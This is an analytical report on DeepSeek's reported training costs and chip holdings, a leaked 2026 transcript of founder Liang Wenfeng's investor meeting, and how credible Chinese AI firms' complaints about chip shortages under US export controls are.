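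This engineering is also evidence about which chips DeepSeek used. The analyst Ben Thompson argues that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow links, such as the H800, and that a lab with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop them. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, cites his argument. It concludes that DeepSeek must use many H800s and could have trained V3 on them alone, but may well own other chips too.

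DeepSeek could have hidden a larger training run for V3 by understating both the amount of text and the GPU-hours, but there is no evidence that it did. It couldn't have lied much about the model's size, because anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, as Epoch AI did. Understating only the hours would also have been hard, because a run of 10 million GPU-hours would mean the chips worked at about 9% of their 16-bit peak, a poor result for engineers this skilled. But if DeepSeek had used twice as much text and twice as many hours as it reported, the chips would still have worked at 35% of their peak. Nobody outside the company can verify the number of tokens, as Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though Epoch AI considers the reported 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of V3's scale.

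The low number of hours looks less strange when V3 is compared with an American model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, for similar or worse results, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so the difference in design accounts for nearly all of the difference in hours. DeepSeek's more impressive claim is that a model that needs so little computation performs so well, and outsiders can test that directly. CSIS reports that American university researchers have reproduced some of DeepSeek's results.

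Amodei also accepted the $6 million figure, though he said he couldn't be sure of it. Evidence that it was false would have helped him, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend export controls. He disputed only that the figure was revolutionary. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 was somewhat weaker than American models from a year earlier, so he thought even a cost eight times lower than theirs would have been on trend.

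Before DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost, Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million, more than three times the later figure. Epoch had to assume how many answers the model generated at each step of reinforcement learning, and chose about 65,000. DeepSeek later reported 512 for a related experiment on a smaller model, so the assumption was probably much too high. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of the original paper because disclosing it would reveal that the company had more chips than it had acknowledged. DeepSeek later reported using only a quarter as many chips for R1 as for V3. If that is true, Patel and colleagues were wrong to infer hidden chips from the omission.

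### How many chips DeepSeek had

A lab can train one model on 2,048 chips while owning many more. The claims that seemed to contradict DeepSeek's paper were mostly about the company's total stock of chips, which the paper didn't mention.

The best-known claim about DeepSeek's chips came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said on CNBC in January 2025, according to a transcript by GoTranscript. He added that the company couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. Wang didn't say where his understanding came from. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" online, which publicized the claim without adding support for it.

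On 31 January, Patel and colleagues published a more careful estimate. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800 and H20 as well as the H100, and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. Their count included about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. CSIS says the rest were 30,000 H20s, some of which may still have been on order.

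If each H20 counts as 15% of an H100, the 50,000 chips SemiAnalysis estimated have the computing power of about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang's claim implies. Amodei had also said 50,000 H100s in interviews, but he corrected himself in a footnote to his essay.

According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, so outsiders can't check its breakdown. DeepSeek's job advertisements offer some support for the general scale. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek boasted in them of access to tens of thousands of chips with no limits on use. Employers have a reason to exaggerate to applicants, but it would be odd for a company to make this claim while trying to convince the world that it had only 2,048 chips.

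Even a much smaller stock of chips would give DeepSeek ample capacity for the research it excluded from its figures. In a year, 20,000 chips can supply 175 million GPU-hours, about 63 times what the V3 run used. DeepSeek couldn't use all of that for research, because it shared its chips with High-Flyer and needed them to serve users. But the comparison shows that the cost of one run is a poor guide to a company's resources.

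In April 2025 the US House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report that cited SemiAnalysis and credited DeepSeek with at least 60,000 Nvidia processors (Claims Journal, 2025). *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* (Tom's Hardware) lists these as the 50,000 Hopper chips SemiAnalysis had estimated, plus 10,000 A100s. The committee's number is therefore SemiAnalysis's estimate with the older A100s added, and it shouldn't count as a second source.

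The committee also changed what the number meant. SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use for all their work combined, but according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek allegedly used banned chips, says Scale AI CEO* (2025) similarly presented Wang's remark that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s as a claim that it had trained its models on banned chips.

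The House Select Committee on the CCP also became firmer in its language about smuggling. Its report, as quoted by ML Strategies, said that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips currently restricted from export to China. Later that month, the committee's weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), stated as fact that chips "were illicitly diverted" to the company. But some chips that are restricted now were legal when Nvidia sold them, including High-Flyer's A100s and any H800s that arrived before October 2023. Of the chips in SemiAnalysis's breakdown, only the 10,000 H100s always needed a licence for export to China.

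In June 2025, a State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade US export controls. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters story, adds that the official declined to say whether the evasion had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters couldn't verify the number, and DeepSeek didn't respond.

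Nvidia denied this, saying its review indicated that DeepSeek had "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The denial supports DeepSeek's account of its training runs but is weak evidence about its whole stock of chips. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, but it knows much less about what middlemen did with the chips afterwards, and confirming the allegation would have hurt it commercially and politically. Everyone could be partly right if DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on legal H800s and used some smuggled H100s for other work.

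DeepSeek probably did have some H100s. SemiAnalysis, the official and Reuters's three sources all thought so, although they may have relied on some of the same people. Wang's figure of 50,000 looks like a mistaken version of the Hopper count. No named person at DeepSeek has confirmed any of these estimates, though its founder reportedly gave a figure of 20,000 chips in private.

### Did Nvidia's records confirm the V3 figure?

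In January 2026 the House committee seemed to produce better evidence: internal documents it had obtained from Nvidia. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, quoted them in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the letter, Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). According to one of the documents, "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training."

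The document's sentence about those hours also appears, word for word, in the abstract of DeepSeek's paper, which had been public since December 2024. The document would be strong confirmation if Nvidia's engineers had measured the hours themselves, but the letter mentions no measurements and gives no date for the document. By far the simplest explanation is that someone at Nvidia copied the sentence from the paper. If so, DeepSeek remains the only source for the number.

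The statements by Nvidia's staff might still slightly support DeepSeek's figure, because the staff had worked with DeepSeek, understood its hardware, and apparently repeated the figure without objecting to it. But an employee who describes a customer's success to managers has little reason to check the figure. Logs from the cluster or notes by an engineer who had watched the training run would be much better evidence. The committee may hold such documents, but its letter doesn't quote any.

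The letter's other main quotation has the same problem. The letter says Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek achieve its gains through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". DeepSeek used those words, preceded by "our", in the V3 report to explain its own low costs. Nvidia may well have helped, and the letter says its records document extensive support, but this phrase isn't evidence of it. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributed the phrase to Nvidia and applied it to R1, without mentioning that DeepSeek had written it about V3.

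Moolenaar complains in his letter that Nvidia helped DeepSeek do so much with weakened chips, which assumes that the V3 figure is roughly true. He also writes that DeepSeek runs on chips restricted from export to China, citing the committee's April 2025 report. These claims are compatible only if the first is about a training run and the second is about everything DeepSeek owns.

### How a narrow figure became a false total

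DeepSeek's wording made its figure easy to misread. The abstract says V3 needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours for its "full training", and the exclusions come later, in the introduction. The paper was accurate, but it gave the most flattering number available, which fits the selective reporting that Milgrom describes. CSIS thinks the paper was "extremely clear" about what it included, yet CSIS itself wrongly said that the figure left out post-training, which DeepSeek's table lists at $10,000.

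News reports then attached the number to the wrong model and compared it with the wrong costs. Fortune (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had released R1 in December and trained it for less than $6 million, but that date and cost were V3's. It also wrote that American rivals had spent far more on their latest models, though it noted that DeepSeek's figure excluded research. DeepSeek's apparent efficiency alarmed investors, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value on 27 January.

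The $294,000 that DeepSeek published as the cost of R1 likewise covered only the last stage of training. The base model had cost about 19 times as much. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* reported that "all told, training costs amounted to $294,000," and compared this with Amodei's projection that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion.

The academic survey *LLMs4All* (2025) also compares the $5.6 million figure for V3 with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 was almost two years older, so ordinary progress would explain much of the gap even if both figures covered the same costs.

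Sceptics also misjudged DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, but DeepSeek had itself said that they were excluded. TechSpot described $1.6 billion as the true cost, but that was SemiAnalysis's estimate of everything DeepSeek had spent on servers, which it could use for years and for many models.

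Amodei says Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considers a better model than V3, so V3's run was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times. He also guessed that the leading American labs had only two or three times as many chips as the 50,000 attributed to DeepSeek. But if 30,000 of DeepSeek's chips were H20s and the American labs mostly had H100s, the American labs had roughly four to six times as much computing power.

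## What did DeepSeek's founder say in public and in private?

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer, has complained about scarce chips in public and, according to a leaked transcript, in private. In the transcript, he also gives figures he had never made public and says his company can buy "noncompliant" chips. The two accounts agree about the shortage, but in private he was talking to his investors, which gave him his own reasons to describe it as he did.

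### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang rarely speaks to journalists. His fullest public remarks are in two interviews with Yu Lili of the Chinese outlet Waves. In the first, translated as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), she asked why High-Flyer had stockpiled 10,000 chips by 2021, which the article identifies as Nvidia A100s. Liang answered that the number had grown gradually, from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000, and that the main motive was curiosity. High-Flyer had acquired the chips before the US controls, so Liang could confirm the number without admitting to a violation.

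He also told her that researchers' thirst for compute is "never-ending". That is probably true, and it makes later complaints about chip shortages harder to interpret, because someone who always wants more compute would feel short of chips with almost any number of them.

When Yu interviewed him again in July 2024, Liang said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term. He said money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. This slightly oversimplified its history with money, since in 2023 he had been talking to possible funders and had found venture capitalists reluctant to pay for research. He also told Yu in 2024 that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster at any time without approval, so the chip shortage wasn't severe enough for him to ration small experiments, though it could still have ruled out large ones.

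Liang gave no chip count in Yu's 2024 interview. Besides its 10,000 publicly known A100s, DeepSeek probably already had the H800s on which it later trained V3. ChinaTalk published a translation of the interview in late 2024, with an introduction that repeats a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Alexandr Wang later made a similar claim on television.

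### How far to trust the transcript

On 20 May 2026, Liang held a closed online meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A 42-page PDF that purports to be a transcript spread across the Chinese internet in late July. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) reproduces a note from the PDF. According to the note, speech-recognition software produced the text from a recording of 3 hours and 44 minutes, an AI tidied it without separating the speakers, and some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 looked for the recording but found no public copy, and no confirmation from Liang or DeepSeek.

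Others have since edited the text. The version that the Chinese finance site Gelonghui presents as complete labels each speaker and has asterisks in place of a competitor's name. Some of its numbers are plainly garbled. At one point Liang seems to list future model sizes of 150, 156 or 255 billion active parameters, which an investor later repeats as 150 to 250 billion.

*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* by 李 and 温 (2026), an article in the newspaper National Business Daily, reports that institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the text's content was genuine. This is useful, but the institutions are unnamed and they confirmed the content only in general terms. An investor could honestly recognise the meeting two months later without knowing whether Liang had said 20,000 chips or 30,000.

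Better evidence comes from Liu (2026), published five weeks before the leak. *DeepSeek Financing Story* describes a four-hour meeting at which Liang called his team very ordinary people and argued that a company wanting 5% of the world's economic output would lose to one that wanted 1%, which would lose in turn to one that wanted 0.1%. Both passages are in the transcript. The transcript also includes a moment Liu recounts, when an investor talked for so long that Liang forgot one of the investor's questions and asked him to repeat it. The accounts differ on one small detail, as Liu says that DeepSeek used Tencent's meeting software, while the host in the transcript mentions Zoom.

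The transcript is probably genuine, since a forger working from Liu's article would still have had to invent hours of consistent technical talk. But Liu reports nothing about chips, so the transcript is the only source for the compute figures, and software may have transcribed them incorrectly.

### The figures

The table converts Liang's main figures into H100e. It assumes that Nvidia's GB300 counts for about 2.5 H100s, as the B200 does.

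| Liang's figure | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's stock: 20,000 "H equivalents" | 20,000 |
| Huawei's allocation: 16,000 Ascend 950s, or 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips | 10,000 |
| Needed to train a model of the largest size: 50,000 GB300s | 125,000 |
| An American rival, if DeepSeek has a twentieth of its compute | 400,000 |

Liang said that most of the 20,000 had arrived in the previous month or two and more machines were on their way. He didn't specify which H-series chip he meant. HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司 梁文峰四小時投資人會議講了甚麼？* changed the wording to H100s, whereas Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* kept the vaguer "H-series". The difference could be large, since 20,000 H20s would be only 3,000 H100e. But Liang described 4,000 B-series chips, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, as a small addition. He is unlikely to have described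 them that way if they would triple or quadruple his stock, so HK01's reading is probably right.

If most of the 20,000 were new, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100e until about the end of March 2026. SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate was about 24,500 H100e. One of the two figures must be very wrong, unless they cover different things. SemiAnalysis included High-Flyer's share of the chips and H20s that may never have arrived, but the 10,000 H800s in its estimate would alone account for all of Liang's implied total.

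The hardware that DeepSeek has acknowledged fits easily within Liang's figure. An A100 does roughly a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so 10,000 A100s and the 2,048 H800s add up to a little over 5,000 H100e. Liang's figure leaves room for a few thousand more chips, but not for anything close to 50,000 H100s.

A rough outside check based on DeepSeek's traffic suggests that 20,000 H100e isn't a suspiciously low figure for its existing stock. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) infers from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that it processes 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day for paying customers. He calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly handle that traffic. By Liang's conversion, DeepSeek's existing stock has about twice the computing power of those chips, which would be enough to serve its customers and leave some for research.

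Liang's loosest figure is that DeepSeek has a twentieth of American compute. In the transcript he puts DeepSeek 12 months behind the United States, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally settles on a simple version in which it is two years behind with a twentieth of the compute. He calls this a "narrative" that he wants to rewrite by closing the gap to six or even three months.

If Liang was comparing total stocks, the rival would have 400,000 H100e. In Epoch AI's comparison, xAI had about 660,000 at the end of 2025, which is 33 times DeepSeek's stock in May and more than 66 times its stock before the new machines arrived. On this reading, DeepSeek was even shorter of chips than he said.

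Liang may have meant the compute that goes into a single model. He said that the largest American model uses about 800 billion parameters at a time, while DeepSeek's models use around 50 billion. Training the American model on the same amount of text would take about 16 times as much computation, which is close to his ratio. American labs don't publish these sizes, so the 800 billion figure is a competitor's guess.

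Either way, the ratio is weaker evidence of unusual efficiency than it sounds. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, a lab two years behind should need only a sixteenth of the compute, and a twentieth is only slightly less. If the lag is one year, the expected saving is fourfold, and DeepSeek would deserve credit for the remaining factor of five. Liang made part of this point when he told the investors that being behind gives a lab more time to find clever methods.

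Liang counted four Huawei chips as equal to one of Nvidia's, which is fair for inference but overstates the power of Huawei's chips for training. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about three times as much inference as an Ascend 950, so Huawei's 16,000 chips would be worth around 5,000 of Nvidia's. For training, he puts the ratio at eight or ten to one, which would make them worth only 1,600 to 2,000. Liang expected the Ascend 950 systems in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, in addition to the 20,000 he already had.

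Liang said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, not counting research. He again treated four Ascends as equal to one GB300, but by Cunningham's ratio for training, the Huawei figure should be at least 400,000. The Nvidia figure is reasonable as a plan. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory train Kimi K3, a Chinese model that uses 104 billion parameters at a time, in about five days. A model that uses 800 billion at a time would take 38 days on the same amount of text.

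DeepSeek's 20,000 H100e equal about 8,000 GB300s, which would need about eight months for the same job. So Liang would want 50,000 chips to finish the run in five or six weeks, but he didn't claim that was a hard minimum. He said DeepSeek could force through a model of that size if it insisted, but couldn't do enough research first.

He even said that DeepSeek couldn't afford such a model if it spent all 50 billion yuan from the funding round. That is about $7.4 billion, or $148,000 for each of the 50,000 chips, which is probably well above even a steep black-market price. The claim makes more sense if it covers a whole research programme, because Cunningham thinks the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model.

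Liang said he would buy every chip he could get at a reasonable price, and would pay a premium. He said DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in the year, so that figure was the most he hoped to spend rather than a budget. At the $20,000 a chip that Amodei's estimate implied for the Hopper generation, DeepSeek could buy about 148,000 chips with that sum. At double the price it could buy 74,000, still nearly four times its stock. If Liang doubted that he could spend the money, his main difficulty was finding sellers.

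### The "noncompliant" cards

In the question session, Liang said that DeepSeek can buy some noncompliant cards, so the big internet companies need Huawei's chips more than it does. DeepSeek was therefore buying the Ascend 950 to help Huawei develop the software around its chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets the passage the same way.

The Chinese for "noncompliant" is "compliant" with a "not" in front, so given how the text was made, a one-syllable error could have reversed the meaning. The context makes that unlikely, because Liang was describing an advantage that DeepSeek had over the internet companies, and they could get compliant cards too.

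Liang didn't say which rules the cards would break. US export controls are the obvious candidate, but Beijing also presses companies to buy domestic chips. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, invested in the round and presumably had people in the meeting. Boasting about defying Beijing in front of them would have been risky, so he more likely meant the US rules.

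He also said that DeepSeek *can* buy such cards, which does not mean that it has. Elsewhere in the transcript, he said that the machines due in the following few months were basically all Nvidia's and that DeepSeek built all its own clusters. Because few powerful Nvidia chips were entering China legally in 2026, these remarks suggest that some of the new hardware was restricted, although H20s or second-hand chips that had entered the country legally could account for part of it.

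Liang's statement deserves more weight than most claims about DeepSeek's chips because it could seriously harm the company in Washington. But it was against his interest only because it leaked. He didn't expect US officials to hear it, and it was good news for investors worried about supply.

Most Chinese readers probably never saw the remark about noncompliant cards. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations, leaves it out but keeps the 20,000 chips, the twentieth and the 50,000 GB300s. It then quotes Liang on his reasons for buying the Ascend 950, starting with the sentence that follows the remark in the transcript. The editors removed that sentence's opening "so", which referred back to the remark. They also stopped quoting just before Liang said that the coming machines were nearly all Nvidia's, though they kept a line about turning money into Nvidia cards.

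Neither Zhang's summary for the business outlet Yicai nor HK01's digest mentions the remark. Despite its title, Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) includes only selected questions and answers because parts of the text are sensitive. Any summary has to leave things out, and no editor has explained this cut. Readers of these versions learned how short of chips DeepSeek was, but not what Liang had said about getting around the shortage.

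Liang seems to have had his own sense of what was safe to repeat. He said Huawei's allocation of 16,000 chips could probably be mentioned in public, but the host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive figures, specifically card counts. Green and Long's argument about which strengths to conceal would predict this split.

### What Liang could gain by sounding short of chips

Liang's private remarks are not necessarily more truthful than his public ones, because he was still addressing an audience and had reasons to emphasize a shortage of computing power. The shortage let him explain what the 50 billion yuan was for and excuse DeepSeek's lag behind the American labs, since he attributed every difference between them, including talent, to computing resources. It also made the models that DeepSeek had already built look more impressive.

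He also adjusted the message to the point he was making. Early in the meeting, while stressing that keeping the team together was DeepSeek's only real challenge, he said the company certainly wasn't short of money or resources. Later, when discussing the gap with the United States, he called resources the biggest bottleneck. Both statements can be defended, because he meant that a chip shortage would delay DeepSeek without stopping it. But an analyst who saw only one of them would get the wrong impression.

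Liang had limited incentive to exaggerate. Liu reports that DeepSeek had mostly settled on its investors before the meeting, so Liang didn't need to win them over. According to Zhang, he was also putting in 20 billion yuan himself, more than anyone else. His interests were close to his listeners', which can make unverified claims more informative. The investors would also have reason to feel cheated if the company later turned out to own twice as many chips as he had said.

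While raising money, he made the awkward admission that he might be unable to spend it, and that whatever he didn't spend would earn about 2% in a bank, while a chip pays for itself in ten months. If he had invented a shortage to justify a large round, he would more likely have claimed that the money would solve it. His complaint about supply is therefore more believable than his ratio of one to twenty, which made his team look good and did him no harm.

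However, DeepSeek was about to seek more money, and Liang may have had later investors in mind. He also couldn't count on secrecy, because ten institutions invested and each could send two people, so about twenty outsiders may have heard the figures. He may have withheld the most sensitive ones even from them.

### The funding pause

DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round within weeks of closing the first, seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion. On 25 July, days after the transcript spread, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company had told some prospective investors it was suspending the deal. Unnamed sources attributed the suspension partly to Liang's frustration over the online reports and said the deal might resume. Fan and Li wrote the story for Bloomberg, which had not verified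 the transcript.

A DeepSeek insider called the story that the leak had disrupted the funding "not credible" and said that most outside reports were false or guesswork, according to 新浪科技's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资？* (2026). The company made no official statement. Fan and Li's account seems more reliable because it is more detailed and cites several people who knew about the deal, though the sources in both accounts are anonymous.

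HK01 reports a suspicion in China that financial backers spread the transcript to create excitement before the second round. If DeepSeek itself was involved, a pause would be hard to explain, because a company that leaked its founder's remarks to attract investors would have little reason to send them away. If the leak caused the pause, Liang was willing to delay at least 10 billion yuan in funding over it, which suggests that he had said things in that meeting that he didn't want outsiders to read.

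## Do the complaints of a chip shortage hold up?

Other Chinese AI leaders besides Liang have complained of too few chips. Most of the public complaints hold up if "shortage" means having fewer chips than American rivals, or too few to serve every customer. It is less clear whether a lack of chips alone has delayed particular models, because the labs that fell behind in 2026 were also losing money and finding it harder to copy American models.

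### Three meanings of "shortage"

A company can have fewer chips than its rivals, too few to meet customer demand or too few for a planned model, and one shortage doesn't imply another. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than the leading American labs in 2024, but 2,048 were enough to train V3. Anthropic probably has many times more chips than DeepSeek, yet World Journal's *中國算力不足 DeepSeek功能降級* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling compute the company's deepest business problem. So a lab can have too few chips for its customers even if no export controls apply to it.

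The table lists the main public statements and what each speaker could gain from being believed. These gains are inferred from the speakers' positions.

| Speaker and date | Audience | Message | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Lin, head of Alibaba's Qwen models, January 2026 | AI conference in Beijing | The US has 10 to 100 times as much compute | More chips for research, an excuse for trailing |
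| Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu, January 2026 | Same conference | The gap with US models may be widening | Public support for Chinese research |
| Martin Lau, president of Tencent, 2025 | Investors | Tencent has enough chips for its own use | Confidence in its AI plans |
| Martin Lau, November 2026 | Investors | A new US rule will slow the next model | Patience with a delay |
| Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, November 2026 | Investors | Compute may be tightest in 2027 and 2028 | A reason to spend less, buyers for Alibaba's own chips |
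| DeepSeek, November 2026 | Users of its app | Too little compute for some long chats | A cheaper free service |

### What the researchers said in Beijing

Tsinghua University and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) hosted the Beijing conference on 10 January 2026. A panel moderator there asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI within three to five years. Lin answered 20% and called that very optimistic, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He said American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours". American labs put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, he said, while Alibaba used most of its own just to deliver services.

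A US-to-China ratio of 10 is about right, but 100 is much too high. UBS analysts estimated that China's large internet companies spent about $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their US peers, Mint reports. If about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China, as Epoch AI estimates, the rest of the world has nine times as much. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which narrows the gap further. A ratio of 100 makes sense only if Lin was comparing Alibaba alone with the whole United States.

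His account of how Alibaba uses its chips has better support. In November 2025 Wu told investors that Alibaba couldn't install servers as fast as demand was growing, ServerNews reports. Even three- to five-year-old chips were running at full capacity. Alibaba gave priority to customers who bought its full range of cloud services over those who only rented chips for simple tasks.

But Alibaba chose to put customers ahead of research, whereas Tencent says it serves its own needs first. So the shortage Lin described partly reflects Alibaba's priorities, and describing it in public might have won his team a larger share of the company's compute. The moderator also wanted more resources for China's AI industry, and closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute.

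Tang said the gap might be widening because American companies keep most of their best models closed, so China's success with open models made the race look closer than it was. His remark wasn't about chips, but Mint quoted him in an article that blames researchers' pessimism on "a bottleneck in chips". The article also quoted Yao Shunyu, who leads Tencent's AI research, as calling chip-manufacturing capacity the primary bottleneck. In ChinaTalk's longer version, Yao raised chips as a problem if compute "ultimately becomes the bottleneck", and said that a shortage of people willing to take risks mattered more. He also thought China had quite a high chance of leading. Of the three speakers, only Lin clearly complained of a chip shortage in the transcript.

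By June, Tang sounded much more confident. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times. Neither remark included a checkable figure, and Tang risked little by making them.

### Why statements to investors count for more

Executives take a greater risk when they mislead investors than when they mislead a conference audience. Conference speakers seldom face a follow-up question, and nobody audits their answers. Regulators can punish a listed company for false statements, and shareholders can sue it. Analysts also question the same executives every three months, with the company's accounts in front of them.

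Executives can still be evasive on earnings calls. Tencent opened its August 2025 call by warning that its forward-looking statements might not come true (Tencent 2025). A company's claim to have "enough" chips is also hard to disprove, because the company decides what the chips have to be enough for.

A prospectus is checked more carefully, because the lawyers and bankers who help prepare it share responsibility for its accuracy. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of in the risk section, since a warning protects them if something goes wrong. A statement there that chips might run short is therefore weak evidence of an actual shortage.

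A complaint about a chip shortage is more informative when the company also gives something up. Alibaba cancelled a planned spin-off of its cloud business in November 2023 and blamed US export controls, which it said "may materially and adversely affect" its ability to serve customers (Lim, 2024, *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*). The cancellation is better evidence of a supply problem than the cautious wording, though Alibaba could have used the controls as an excuse if it had other doubts about the spin-off.

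Zhipu and another lab, MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised more than $1 billion between them. In the first half of the year, Zhipu lost 2 billion yuan and MiniMax lost $358 million, according to HK01's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*. Losses that large are good evidence that both labs depend on outside money, but little evidence of whether they could find enough chips if they had it.

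### Tencent's change of message

Lau first told analysts in November 2023, soon after the United States banned sales of the H800 to China, that Tencent had enough chips to keep developing its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations", the South China Morning Post reported. In May 2025 he said Tencent's "pretty strong stockpile" would last for a few more generations, according to *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* in Tom's Hardware. He explained that Tencent was getting very good results from smaller clusters than American companies thought necessary. In August he again said it had enough chips for training, Li (2025) reports in *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*.

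That November, Lau said Tencent had enough chips for internal use but that a shortage was slowing the growth of its cloud business, according to Sun in the business site TMTPost. Both statements can be true, because Tencent served itself before renting chips to others. They also let Tencent reassure investors who feared that export controls would hurt its models, and blame slow cloud growth on a cause outside the company. Morningstar analysts, citing the assurance about chips, wrote that Tencent's results helped to dispel concerns about its AI plans.

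Tencent's spending suggests that it didn't consider the shortage urgent, or couldn't find much to buy. It made only 13.0 billion yuan of capital investments in the third quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier (Tencent 2025). It held 102.4 billion yuan of net cash, so lack of money was clearly not the reason. A quarter earlier, Tencent had blamed export restrictions for its reduced spending, but now it said that its existing chips were sufficient, according to KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter*. Perhaps Tencent couldn't buy the chips it wanted but could manage without them, which would be a milder shortage than its earlier explanation implied.

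Tencent then began to acquire much more compute. It agreed to rent Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia for more than $1.2 billion, the Financial Times reported in December 2025. In 2026 it signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres run by the American company Oracle, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). The lease was worth about $7 billion. The reports didn't name the chips, but the price best fits the Hopper generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. If they were H100s or H200s, the lease alone would have given Tencent five times as much compute as Liang said DeepSeek had.

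Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to minus 69.1 billion yuan. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that it would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for compute, so Tencent prepaid about 86 billion yuan.

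These expensive purchases are evidence that Tencent really did want more chips, although rising prices gave it another reason to buy early. Lau said in August 2026 that Tencent could resell its existing orders at a profit of more than 30%. His assurances in 2025 may still have been true, because he said Tencent had enough chips for the models it was then planning, and its plans later grew.

On 18 November 2026, two days after BIS announced its rule on overseas data centres, Lau told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He expected Tencent's next model to take longer. But The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue* reports that his colleague James Mitchell said the rule wouldn't substantially affect cloud revenue, because that business mostly ran finished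 models and could use Chinese chips.

Lau's warning is fairly believable because it was bad news for shareholders and the rule restricts exactly the kind of compute Tencent had been renting. ServerNews' *Tencent* adds that Oracle withdrew from the lease in November. Still, Lau gave no date for the next model, so nobody can tell how much the rule delayed it. He also stressed that everyone would suffer, which made Tencent look no worse than its competitors.

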